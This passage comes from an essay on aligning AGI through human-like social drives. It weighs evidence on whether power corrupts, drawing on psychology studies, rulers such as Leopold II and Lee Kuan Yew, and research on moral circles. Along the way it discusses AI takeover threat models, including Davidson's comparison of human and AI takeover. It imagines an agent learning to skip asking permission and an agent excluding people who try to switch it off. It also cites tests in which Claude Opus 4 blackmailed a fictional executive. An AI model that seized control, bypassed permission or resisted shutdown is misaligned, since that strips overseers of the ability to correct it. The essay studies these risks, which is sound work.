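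These results have replicated poorly. Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated the greed study four times in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* (2017), and another team repeated it a year later. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop count both attempts as failures in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021). The largest test so far, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* by Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India and tested 35 hypotheses about class. About half held up, but Piff's finding about lying in negotiations, which came from 108 people, did not. Batruch and colleagues concluded that people from higher classes seem more oriented towards both themselves and others.

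Andreoni and colleagues tested how rich and poor people behave when they don't know they are being studied. In a medium-sized Dutch city, researchers in postal uniforms put 360 envelopes through the wrong doors, half at expensive houses and half at cheap rented flats. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, more than ninety times that of the poor ones. The envelopes were semi-transparent, so the householder could see a card from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, along with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use.

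Rich households returned 81 per cent of the envelopes and poor households 38 per cent. For envelopes with banknotes, the figures were 77 and 28 per cent. Those with transfer cards allow a fairer comparison, because a rich household has less use for a €20 note, and the figures for them were 86 and 48 per cent. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes as the weeks passed after payday, while rich households did not. The team checked whether poor people knew how to return a misdelivered letter and whether postal workers in poor districts were stealing the envelopes, but neither explained the gap.

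The experiment measured only one small kindness in one city, but it is far better evidence than a laboratory negotiation because nobody was performing for a researcher. The payday result also gives some support to the optimists' suggestion that hardship makes people less caring. But a shortage of money is unlikely to explain all of the difference in helping. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a field study using lost letters, found more helping in suburbs whose residents had more education and higher-status jobs, but no consistent effect of economic resources.

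We can learn little about power over other people from either side of this dispute. A millionaire or his cleaner who finds Joost's letter on the mat can keep it, but has no other power over Joost. Wealth makes people less dependent on others, but neighbours, courts and police can usually still hold them to account.

### Putting one person in charge

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson set out an influential theory of how power affects people in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argued that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people pay more attention to what they might gain and act more readily on their impulses. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they are more watchful and restrained. The theory also predicts that powerful people tend to see others in terms of their usefulness.

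In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of strangers tell each other about experiences that had caused them great suffering, while sensors recorded their heart activity. Listeners with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion, apparently because they were less interested in forming a relationship with the speaker. They were no worse at recognising what the speaker felt.

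That detail is important for anyone designing an agent, but the study measured how powerful people already felt in their lives and didn't give anyone power. People who feel powerful may differ from others in many ways. For example, a naturally cool and confident person might have been just as unmoved by a stranger's grief before being promoted.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders in their games the power to decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that benefited the group, or one that paid them more but left the group as a whole worse off. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose the harmful options more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more options to choose from.

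A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Abuse of position was most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Honest people at first abused their position less than others, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This resembles the slow loss of scruples that pessimists fear in an AGI. Part of the first experiment's result may have a simpler explanation, though, because someone with more ways to take money may take more even if his character hasn't changed.

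Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They asked 102 students how important it was to them to be caring, fair and so on, which they called "moral identity". The students then wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Afterwards, each could take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win anything. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Of those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

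A survey of working adults found the same pattern. DeCelles and her colleagues explain it by moral awareness, or how readily someone notices that a choice has a moral side. Feeling powerful seemed to increase this awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduce it in others. Serena Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001). Students sat either in a professor's chair or in the guest's chair across the desk, then divided tedious exercises between themselves and another student. In the professor's chair, students who generally cared about other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who saw relationships as a kind of trade took on less.

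These results come from small groups. Batruch and colleagues calculated that a 101-person experiment in their own field, with a similar design, had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of this kind. Effects found in such small studies are often exaggerated or flukes. Remembering a time when one felt powerful is also very different from having power. None of these studies of power has been tested nearly as much as Dana's wiggle-room experiment, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for settling which is right.

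### What the explanations predict for an edited agent

There are three common explanations for why powerful people behave badly. Power may corrupt them by changing what they want. It may free them to act on motives they already had, good or bad. Or it may make them pay less attention to other people, so that they can still care about others but seldom have that care aroused. All three could be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about an agent whose designers copied only some human drives.

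If power corrupts, good initial drives are not enough. In Byrnes's terms, a leader who pays himself extra gets a reward, nothing unpleasant follows, and he becomes slightly more inclined to do it again. Designers could leave out the lust for power, which would remove some of the reward. The link with testosterone suggests that part of human corruption may depend on bodily traits an AGI would lack, although a link with natural hormone levels can't show that the hormone is the cause. But an agent without any lust for power would still want other things. If it cured more patients whenever it skipped asking permission, it would learn to skip asking. This kind of corruption comes from learning, so good behavior in the first year would not reassure the designers.

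If power frees what was already there, the original design matters much more. An agent without spite would have none to release, and one that took real pride in honesty might become more honest as its power grew, like DeCelles's students with a strong moral identity. This is the best argument for editing drives. But power would also release any imbalance the designers had left in. An agent with too much sympathy and too little respect for people's choices might hold back from drugging the unhappy only while someone could stop it, so its behaviour would get worse as it gained power even if its values stayed the same.

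Bendahan's results are hard to reconcile with the view that power only reveals character, since on that view the honest leaders should have kept behaving well. A defender could reply that a questionnaire measures honesty badly, and that a few rounds with real money revealed who was actually honest. Experimenters could settle this by taking power away from the same leaders. If power had only let them act on desires they already had, they should return to their earlier conduct at once, but if it had changed what they wanted, some of the selfishness should remain, at least in private.

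Reduced attention is a different kind of problem, because adjusting the strength of the drives might not solve it. On Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward works only while the agent is thinking about another person. A minister who would weep at the sight of a flooded village may never visit one, and doubling his sympathy won't help the villagers if he never thinks about them. If designers copied a human tendency to attend mainly to people one needs, the agent could have strong compassion but rarely feel it.

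Designers would have more ways to correct this than to correct corruption. They could reward the agent for finding out how its plans affect people, or bring those people to its attention whenever it considered a plan. But Van Kleef's listeners suggest that this might not be enough. They sat facing a suffering person and could tell what that person felt, yet the more powerful they felt, the less it moved them. In Byrnes's model, that looks more like a change in the "friend" setting or in bodily arousal than a failure to notice, and rewarding the agent for paying attention would not correct such a change.

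## What rulers with few checks on them show

Rulers with few checks on their power are the nearest human case to an agent that nobody can stop. Some controlled millions of lives for decades and had an enormous amount to gain by behaving badly. Experiments in which psychologists seat a student in a professor's chair for an hour cannot reproduce that degree of power.

Rulers with few checks on them have a discouraging record. In 1887 the British historian Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely," in a letter to a colleague he thought had judged past popes too gently. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist quote the second half of that sentence as evidence that people behave badly when they have unchecked power over others.

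Acton added that great men are almost always bad men. That could be true even if power never changed anybody, because bad men might be better at becoming great. A cruel ruler may have been cruel before he took power, may need cruelty to keep it, or may have become cruel because he had it.

These explanations have different implications for an AGI. Politics favours people who badly want power, but designers would choose an AGI's drives. An agent without rivals would not need terror to stay in power. But power could still corrupt an agent that kept learning, so the pessimists need evidence that power changes rulers.

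### Who gets to rule

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that ruthless people often rise to power. They focus on four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think that Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed such traits, and that people like them may be unusually common among leaders. Such people tend to crave power, and in a country without the rule of law, anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage.

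Selection of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a hundred is ruthless and that a ruthless person is fifty times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator. There would then be 50 ruthless dictators for every 99 others, so about a third of all dictators would be ruthless even though power had not changed any of them.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm than in those who did more good. Political chaos may also bring ruthless people to power and independently cause atrocities. They also accept that power tends to corrupt, citing Bendahan's experiments with leaders who set their own pay. So they make a good case that selection matters, but they don't show how much of the harm it explains.

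### One king, two countries

Leopold II is a particularly useful case because he ruled two countries at once. He inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and reigned until he died in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats his rule as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man governed under two sets of institutions.

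In Belgium, Leopold had to work with an elected parliament. He resented this and twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked. Still, workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and in 1886 he backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment. He also supported an 1889 law, progressive for its time, that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

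No parliament limited Leopold II in the Congo, which he never visited. In 1891 his government there claimed all "vacant" land, including most of the forests where rubber grew. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) explains that the government leased large areas to private companies and made Africans gather rubber as a form of tax. In the territory of one company, Abir, each man owed four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages at the villagers' expense and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Soldiers took hostages, and they burned villages and massacred people in places that repeatedly missed their quotas.

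The soldiers of Leopold's colonial force had low salaries and earned much of their income from commissions. They cut off hands to prove how many rebels they had killed. According to Bueno de Mesquita, they soon began mutilating people indiscriminately because more hands meant more money. In 1903 a decree limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but Roes found that officials in Brussels also made clear that revenue should keep rising.

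Bueno de Mesquita repeats an estimate that as many as ten million people may have died. Roes thinks nobody can give a firm figure, because population records are poor and because epidemics, famine and falling birth rates also reduced the population. He does not think this excuses the regime, whose forced labour helped spread disease and hunger. In 1908, after years of foreign protest, Leopold had to hand the Congo over to the Belgian state.

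Leopold II was a reforming king in Belgium during the same years that he was a murderous ruler in the Congo. Neither a gradual change in his character nor the way he came to the throne can therefore explain why he ruled the two countries so differently.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bueno de Mesquita attributes the difference to the number of people whose support Leopold needed. He calls these people the "winning coalition". A ruler draws them from the "selectorate", the larger group of everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the rewards.

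Suppose a ruler has 10 million francs to spend on staying in power. He can give each supporter 100,000 francs if he needs only 100 of them, but if he needs a million, he can give each only ten francs and would do better to build a railway they can all use. A small coalition is also more loyal. If a rival would choose his own 100 supporters at random from a selectorate of a million, a supporter who helped him take power would have only a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen.

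Bueno de Mesquita, in *Dateline Congo*, says the quality of a ruler's work depends on how many people he "has to keep happy". By his account, Leopold II needed broad support in Belgium and earned it with good policies. In the Congo he needed only his agents and soldiers, so he let them get rich and kept the rest of the wealth for himself.

Racism is an obvious alternative explanation, since Leopold might have cared about Belgians but not about Africans. Bueno de Mesquita responds by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who ruled from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also relied on a small group of supporters, looted the country and left its people poor. His case is good evidence that a ruler can plunder the Congo without being racist, but it doesn't show that racism made no difference to how Leopold ruled.

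Leopold's personal choices may also explain less than the comparison suggests. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with helping to extend the vote to all Belgian men, but parliament agreed to that in 1893 during a general strike. Roes objects to histories of the Congo that focus on the king's character. The colonial state was short of money and had little control over its distant officials, who borrowed methods from the slave and ivory traders already working in the region. The neighbouring French Congo also used concession companies. A kinder king might have struggled to stop every local atrocity, though he would not have kept demanding more revenue from officials who committed them.

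Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the ruler of the Congo comes closest to the real Leopold. In terms of the earlier inequality, Leopold's wish to behave well, *v*, was very weak, at least towards strangers, and Belgium's institutions made up for it. Nobody could have detected this weakness from his first twenty years as king, and designers could not detect a similar weakness from an AGI's good conduct under supervision.

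The theory is less gloomy than it looks, though, for an agent that needs no supporters. Dictators neglect the public partly because any money they spend on it could have gone to the cronies who keep them in office. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a dictator can choose to spend whatever is left over on good works, although few do. An AGI that needed nobody would have no reason to buy the public's support and no cronies to pay, so its treatment of people would depend on what it wanted.

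### Rulers who inherited power

Hereditary monarchs help to separate a ruler's traits from the ambition that usually brings people to power. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied whether able European monarchs from the tenth century to the eighteenth made their states stronger. Because a thriving state might also have made its ruler look able, they used differences in inbreeding among the monarchs, whose families had married relatives for centuries. More inbred heirs tended to be less able, and the degree of inbreeding varied from reign to reign more or less by accident.

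Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 331 monarchs in 13 states. According to NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in a ruler's ability improved the state's performance by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. They found that ability made no difference where parliaments limited the monarch's power.

This supports the view that an AGI's built-in drives would matter a great deal, since the personal qualities of unconstrained rulers seem to have shaped how their states fared. But the study measured ability, and an able ruler may not be kind. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more capable monarchs tended to expand their territory, which was often bad for the people already living in the land they added.

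It is hard to tell from a long reign whether power changed the ruler, because other things change too. Nero became emperor of Rome at sixteen, in 54 CE, and ancient writers praised the government of his early years. He had his mother killed in 59. His rule grew worse after one of his two chief advisers died in 62 and the other, the philosopher Seneca, withdrew from public life. Power may have corrupted him, but he had also lost the people who restrained him, and he had been a boy when he started.

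Even a ruler who turns cruel soon after taking office may have been cruel all along. Bueno de Mesquita says autocrats are in most danger of losing power during their first year or two, so they have a reason to imitate democrats until they feel secure enough to show their "true colors". To tell whether power corrupted a ruler or he had been hiding his cruelty, one would need to know whether he kept getting worse long after he was safe, without a new threat or the loss of an adviser to explain it.

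### Lee Kuan Yew and other restrained rulers

Byrnes's imaginary optimist answers Acton with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. The optimist says Lee had plenty of power for thirty years "yet stayed pretty sane and humble". Bueno de Mesquita also names Lee as an autocrat who used power relatively well, as do Althaus and Baumann.

Much of Lee's record supports this. Singapore became rich under him, most of its people moved into decent public housing, and he did not loot the state as Mobutu did. He also gave up the premiership at 67, though he stayed in the cabinet for another two decades.

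Lee's opponents fared much worse. In February 1963 the security police arrested more than a hundred left-wing politicians, trade unionists and others, and held them without trial. Britain and Malaya shared in the decision, and historians still argue about how serious the communist threat was. But detention without trial continued long after independence. The government held Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, for 23 years from 1966 and did not lift its last restrictions on him until 1998. In 1987 it detained 22 people, including church workers and lawyers, over an alleged Marxist conspiracy. Lee and his colleagues also brought ruinous defamation suits against opposition politicians.

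Calling Lee "humble" is hard to defend. In remarks that The Straits Times printed in 1987, he said that Singapore owed its progress to his government's interference in people's personal lives, including who their neighbours were and what language they used. The government decided what was right, he said, and "never mind what the people think". He seems to have cared about Singaporeans but given little weight to their choices when they disagreed with him. Caring about people meets only half of the standard for a benign agent, and it is the half that Sympathy Reward alone might produce.

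Lee's record is weak evidence that power corrupts, however. The mass arrests came less than four years after he took office, so decades in power did not cause his harshness towards opponents. He also faced some checks. Singapore held elections, although his party won every seat at four of them in a row, and as a small island dependent on trade, it had to keep the confidence of foreign investors.

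Some rulers gave up far more. Althaus and Baumann mention Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited most of the dictator Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and, within three years, accepted a constitution that left him little more than a ceremonial role. He may have acted from prudence as much as principle, since his grandfather had lost the Spanish throne and his brother-in-law had recently lost the Greek one. Mikhail Gorbachev, also on their list, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989 without sending in tanks. He had risen through the Soviet Communist Party, which did little to favor gentle people, so selection does not always produce tyrants. But Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania under him in 1991, and by then the Soviet Union could barely afford its empire.

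The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius is a better example for the optimists. He had almost as much power over others as anyone has ever had, and no parliament or electorate could remove him. In the *Meditations*, his private notes, he told himself not to turn into a Caesar and to act as a pupil of Antoninus, his adoptive father and predecessor. Antoninus was dead by then and could not reward him. This is very close to Byrnes's idea of pride felt before an imagined audience.

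Even so, Marcus Aurelius lived up to the standards of the people he admired, and those standards allowed slavery and years of war on the Danube. He also left the empire to his son Commodus, who became a notorious tyrant.

### A human ruler or an AI

The history of dictators raises the question of whether a person who gained supreme power with AI's help would be safer than an AI that took power itself. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness, whereas developers can monitor an AI during training and try to reward only good conduct. He also thinks a human who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or want revenge, while an AI would be less likely to hurt people for its own satisfaction.

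Davidson recognises that selection affects AIs too, since safety training would have at least partly failed in any AI that seized power. He also thinks people know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans. If AI values could vary more widely, the AIs that took over might come from a much worse extreme, even if the average AI were kinder than the average person. He replies that training might fail to make an AI accept human control but still give it mostly good values.

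A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed, recalling that he and others had discussed the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average. Davidson cited the AIs of early 2025 as evidence, calling them "really nice and ethical", but that evidence looks weaker after tests later that year in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive. He also warned that future AIs would learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness.

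An AGI with edited human drives would partly resemble both the human rulers and the AIs that Davidson compares. If its designers managed to leave out spite, it would lack the motives that make Davidson most afraid of a human ruler. People would also understand some of its drives from their own experience, so its values might be less mysterious than those of other AIs. But it would keep learning after its designers stopped choosing what to reward, so it would lack one of the advantages Davidson sees in AI.

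How the agent came to power would also matter. An agent that seized control against people's wishes would already have shown too little respect for their choices, however much it cared about their comfort. People would learn less about its values from its rule if they had put it in charge themselves.

Davidson argues in favour of human rulers that people often behave badly as a means to something else. Someone who already led the world and had every material comfort would have fewer reasons to mistreat others, so he might behave better once his power was secure. The same reasoning applies to AGI. Bueno de Mesquita expects most autocrats to behave worse when they feel safe, but the autocrats he studied still had supporters to pay and could lose everything.

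### What no ruler has had

Every ruler has depended on other people. Leopold could not have collected rubber without agents to demand it and villagers to gather it, and even Stalin needed policemen who would obey him. This dependence sometimes protected people, since a king needs living subjects to pay taxes and serve in his army. It also made rulers dangerous, because anyone they depended on might turn against them. Stalin had many of his own generals and party officials shot, at least partly because he saw them as threats. An agent that needed nobody and feared nobody would lack both the king's reason to keep people alive and Stalin's reason to kill them. We cannot tell from history which difference would matter more, because no ruler has ever been in that position.

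Rulers also grow old. Bueno de Mesquita points out that Leopold and Mobutu both lost the Congo after they were known to be terminally ill, when their supporters could no longer count on them for future rewards. Althaus and Baumann imagine what might have happened if Hitler or Stalin had had an obedient AGI and could have avoided death by copying his mind into a computer. Stalin died in 1953, and within weeks his successors began releasing prisoners from the labour camps. An agent that does not age might never have a successor to undo what it has done.

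## Whom the instincts would count, and what speed and isolation would change

A social drive protects only those who trigger it. Leopold II may have felt for Belgian workers but not for the Congolese villagers he never saw. An agent with copied drives would also have a moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings its drives respond to. Its designers would want that circle to include every human. People form theirs through crude innate cues and a lot of learning, among others who live and talk at the same speed.

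### How something comes to count as someone

The simple innate detectors in Byrnes's account respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. He describes the brainstem's face detector as responding to little more than three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, experience then adds other triggers, so a friend's handwriting or a news report about strangers can eventually set off the same reaction.

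Learning leaves many borderline cases for people's social instincts. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, these instincts reliably extend to family members and reliably don't extend to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may read an essay about them, or notice that his friends have started to worry about them, and begin to care. People can also stop responding to something as if it were alive. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC. That would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues.

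People also have a motive to exclude others from their concern. Sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant, and people can relieve that feeling by helping or by ceasing to notice the pain. *Social drives 1* lists five ways of not noticing. Suppose a machine in a cotton mill has crushed a boy's hand. The owner can stay out of the weaving room, think of his workers as parts of the machinery, decide that the boy's family are troublemakers, tell himself that one boy hardly matters, or believe a foreman who says the boy is recovering well.

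Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone keeps looking. He suggests that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back to what worries them, and that love and a general interest in people also help. An agent built without anxiety might be calmer, but it might also look away more easily. Byrnes would make paying attention to people at least somewhat rewarding in itself.

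Pride in being compassionate can also leave people out. We judge how compassionate Alice is by watching her with someone who is suffering, so we learn nothing about her if she is abroad and unaware of it. Byrnes thinks this explains why people often blame someone who gets involved in a problem without solving it, and ignore those who stayed away. An agent that learned its pride from such judgments might feel worse about a village it had helped a little than about one it had never contacted.

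### Indifference and misplaced care

An agent could make two opposite mistakes about who counts. It could be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on things that have no feelings. Byrnes gives teddy bears as a silly example of the second mistake and Blake Lemoine as a real one. Lemoine, a Google engineer, tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA in 2022 because he believed it was sentient.

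Indifference is the more obvious danger, and it could affect some people more than others. An agent running an economy would encounter most people as database entries, with no face or voice to trigger its social instincts. People who chose to become minds running on computers might not have faces.

Misplaced care would be mostly harmless in a person, who can own only a limited number of teddy bears, but it could become a serious problem in an agent with factories. Suppose the agent's sympathy gives a smiling doll one-thousandth of the weight it gives a person. Eight trillion dolls would then matter as much to the agent as eight billion people, and it could keep the dolls smiling much more easily than the people.

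Byrnes notes that sympathy should in theory tempt people to imagine happy minds everywhere so that they can share the joy, but he struggles to think of examples. Few people even want to watch a film in which everyone is content throughout. This is mildly reassuring, but people have never been able to create happy minds in vast numbers, and a superhuman agent might be. Intelligence would not necessarily stop an agent from responding to imagined minds as if they were real, since people cry over characters they know to be fictional.

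### Would the agent prefer its own kind?

A reader of Byrnes's 2022 series objected that humans have a lot of sympathy for one another, less for apes, less still for the mammals they farm, and almost none for microbes. The underlying instinct may be to be kind to others in proportion to how much they resemble oneself. If so, an AGI with a faithful copy of that instinct would be kind to other AGIs, and might care as little about humans as humans do about microbes.

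Byrnes replied that he doesn't think resemblance is part of the instinct. Dogs can be nice to people and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs, and a dog probably has little idea what it looks like. People love elephants for their cute faces and the way they move. On this view, the instinct responds to cues, and programmers can choose them. He thinks it would be easy to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

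This is a good answer for the innate detectors, but learning could make resemblance matter again. The associations an agent learned from its own feelings would fit a copy of itself almost perfectly but a human only roughly, so it might sympathise with the copy more accurately and more often. Byrnes also admits that if AGIs developed their instincts by cooperating with one another in a simulation, nobody could predict whether they would later treat humans as friends, outsiders or objects.

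People need very little in common to take sides. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they had preferred paintings by either Klee or Kandinsky. The boys then divided points, worth small sums of money, between anonymous members of the two groups. On one sheet, the options ranged from 7 points for a boy in their own group and 1 for a boy in the other, to 19 for their own and 25 for the other. Many boys gave up points for their own group to keep the other group behind, though the groups had never met and the boys had nothing to gain personally.

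*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 results and found that people cooperate somewhat more with members of their own group. The difference was larger when both parties knew they shared a group, which suggests that they do so partly because they expect fellow members to return the favour. If so, a superhuman agent might cooperate more with its copies than with humans, because it could expect far more useful favours from them.

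### Altruism and hostility

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) explains how favouritism might have evolved. In its model, each individual is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them ("parochial"). An altruist gives up an amount *c* to produce a benefit *b* that all *n* members of the group share equally, and so loses *c* − *b*/*n* overall. Hostile individuals miss the gains from dealing peacefully with outsiders. Within any one group, therefore, individuals who are both selfish and tolerant do best.

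War can reverse this. A meeting between two groups turns hostile with probability 1 minus the product of their tolerant fractions. If nine-tenths of each group are tolerant, that is 1 − 0.81, or 19 per cent. Only hostile altruists fight, since selfish members won't risk their lives for the group. The group with more fighters tends to win, and its offspring replace the dead on both sides.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 individuals over many thousands of generations. Most of the time, the population consisted mainly of either hostile altruists or tolerant egoists. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread without the other. When hostile altruists predominated, 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans based on archaeology and ethnography.

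The simulation shows that altruism could have evolved this way, though not that it did. The model gives altruism and hostility separate genes and shuffles them freely, so tolerant altruists keep being born, but they keep losing. A designer could still build one, which is what leaving out spite is meant to achieve. But if rival groups of AIs later competed for territory or computing power, the same selection might favour the ones that had hostility put back.

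Resemblance cannot fully explain whom people care about either. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked Americans to place 30 entities in one of four zones, from an inner circle (3 points) to outside the moral boundary (0 points). The 117 people whose answers they used scored 44 out of 90 on average. Someone who put every human except villains in the inner circle and everything else outside the boundary would score 45, but participants spread their concern more thinly over more entities.

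Family and friends came first, followed by the participants' own group, revered people, stigmatised people and outsiders. Next came intelligent animals, then the environment, simpler animals and plants. Villains came last, even though a murderer is much more like the person judging him than a plant is. People can therefore rank lower because of what they do. An agent that inherited this way of ranking might care about humans in general but exclude those who tried to switch it off.

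### Pets, livestock and wildlife

People already have enormous power over other animals, so how they treat animals is a fair test of how beings with human instincts treat the weak. That treatment varies greatly. Americans spend roughly $150 billion a year on their pets, while people worldwide slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens.

Pets do best, but their owners still decide where they live and whether they breed. People who buy pugs love them, yet the dogs often struggle to breathe because breeders have given them the flat, big-eyed faces that people find appealing. An agent whose sympathy responded to smiling faces could similarly start to alter people so that they triggered its sympathy more strongly.

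People have a conflict of interest about livestock that they mostly don't have about pets. A pig is about as similar to a human as a dog is, but people want to eat pigs. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012) that people attributed less mental life to animals they considered edible, and played down the minds of food animals when they expected to eat meat soon. This fits Byrnes's account of motivated indifference better than it fits a simple preference for similar beings.

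Humans would probably be of no use to an AGI as food, so wildlife is a closer parallel than livestock. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018) that the world's livestock outweigh its wild mammals by about fourteen to one. Hunters caused some of that imbalance, but a great deal of it was caused by farmers who wanted the land and had nothing against wild animals. Even elephants, which people are fond of, have lost much of their range. An agent that was fond of humans in the same way might still build its power stations where we live.

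An optimist can point out that humans, unlike elephants, could tell the agent in plain language what they want, and that its detectors would respond to speech. But speech may not be enough, since for centuries most slaveholders ignored what slaves told them.

The evidence from animals applies less directly if designers tune the agent to humans, as Byrnes proposes. He would have it care about people specifically and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He says people mostly do want that "when it's costless". That condition explains why people treat pugs better than pigs, and designers would have to make sure that an AGI's concern for humans did not carry the same condition.

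### Does the circle widen?

The philosopher Peter Singer gives a more hopeful account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that concern for others began with relatives and neighbours who could return a favour. Once people had to justify their conduct to one another, they needed reasons that others could accept. "Because it benefits me" was not good enough, and "because it benefits my tribe" would not persuade anyone outside the tribe. Singer thinks the same reasoning extends concern to all humans and then to every creature that can suffer.

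History partly supports him. Abolitionists ended legal slavery, and Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues write in *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* that modern people extend concern to beings their ancestors would never have considered. In 2012 New Zealand agreed to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person. Security may help as well as argument. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from decades of surveys that people who grow up without worrying about survival become more tolerant of outsiders. A superhuman agent would be very secure and very good at following arguments, so it ought to extend its concern widely.

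Both halves of this claim have counterexamples. In his essay *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen points out that some beings have lost the standing they once had, including gods, dead ancestors and sacred animals. The Mesopotamian statues are another example. World meat production has also roughly tripled since Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and intensive farming is well established in some of the safest and best-educated countries, where people who bought meat had both security and access to good arguments against it.

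Even if Singer is right, a wider circle would not necessarily be good for humans. Suppose an agent comes to care equally about every mind that can suffer, and shares the world with a trillion sentient programs. Eight billion humans would then be less than 1 per cent of the minds it cared about. It might move us out of the way with regret, as a fair-minded council might demolish one house to build a hospital. Designers who want the agent to be benign towards humans cannot just aim for the widest possible circle.

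### One victim or eight billion

People inside the circle may still count for less when there are many of them. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 and let them donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. But Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023 and found no such effect, so those figures are unreliable.

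Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) reported in *Compassion Fade* that compassion can begin to decline with the second victim. People felt more for one endangered child than for two, and were more willing to give to the one. The effect reversed when the researchers described several children as a single unit, so the number of children alone did not cause it.

People may be unable to feel for a crowd because they can picture only one person at a time. Or they may turn their feelings down because they expect that caring about so many will demand too much of them. Cameron and Payne tested these explanations in *Escaping Affect* (2011) by telling some participants, but not others, that they would be asked to donate. Only those who expected the request felt less for eight children than for one. This supports the second explanation, which is the one Byrnes's theory of looking away would predict.

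If attention limits how many people we can feel for, a faster AGI that could consider people one by one might feel for far more of them than we can. But if we feel less for large groups because we expect helping them to be a burden, greater capacity wouldn't solve the problem, because an AGI responsible for billions would have more to gain than anyone from not feeling their distress.

A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that stage fright, unlike compassion, gets worse as the number of people grows. Byrnes answered that a performer can look from one real face to another, whereas a report of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the cues that trigger social drives directly. This was a tentative guess, but it suggests that designers might maintain an agent's compassion by showing it individual people as well as totals.

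Fading compassion would be dangerous in a powerful agent. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's distress grows with the square root of the number of victims. A hundred deaths would then distress it only ten times as much as one, and the death of all eight billion people about 89,000 times as much. If it wanted to complete some project 100,000 times as much as it wanted to avoid a single death, it would go ahead even if the project killed everyone.

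Making distress strictly proportional to the number of victims would solve that problem, but it would also strengthen the pull towards forced bliss.

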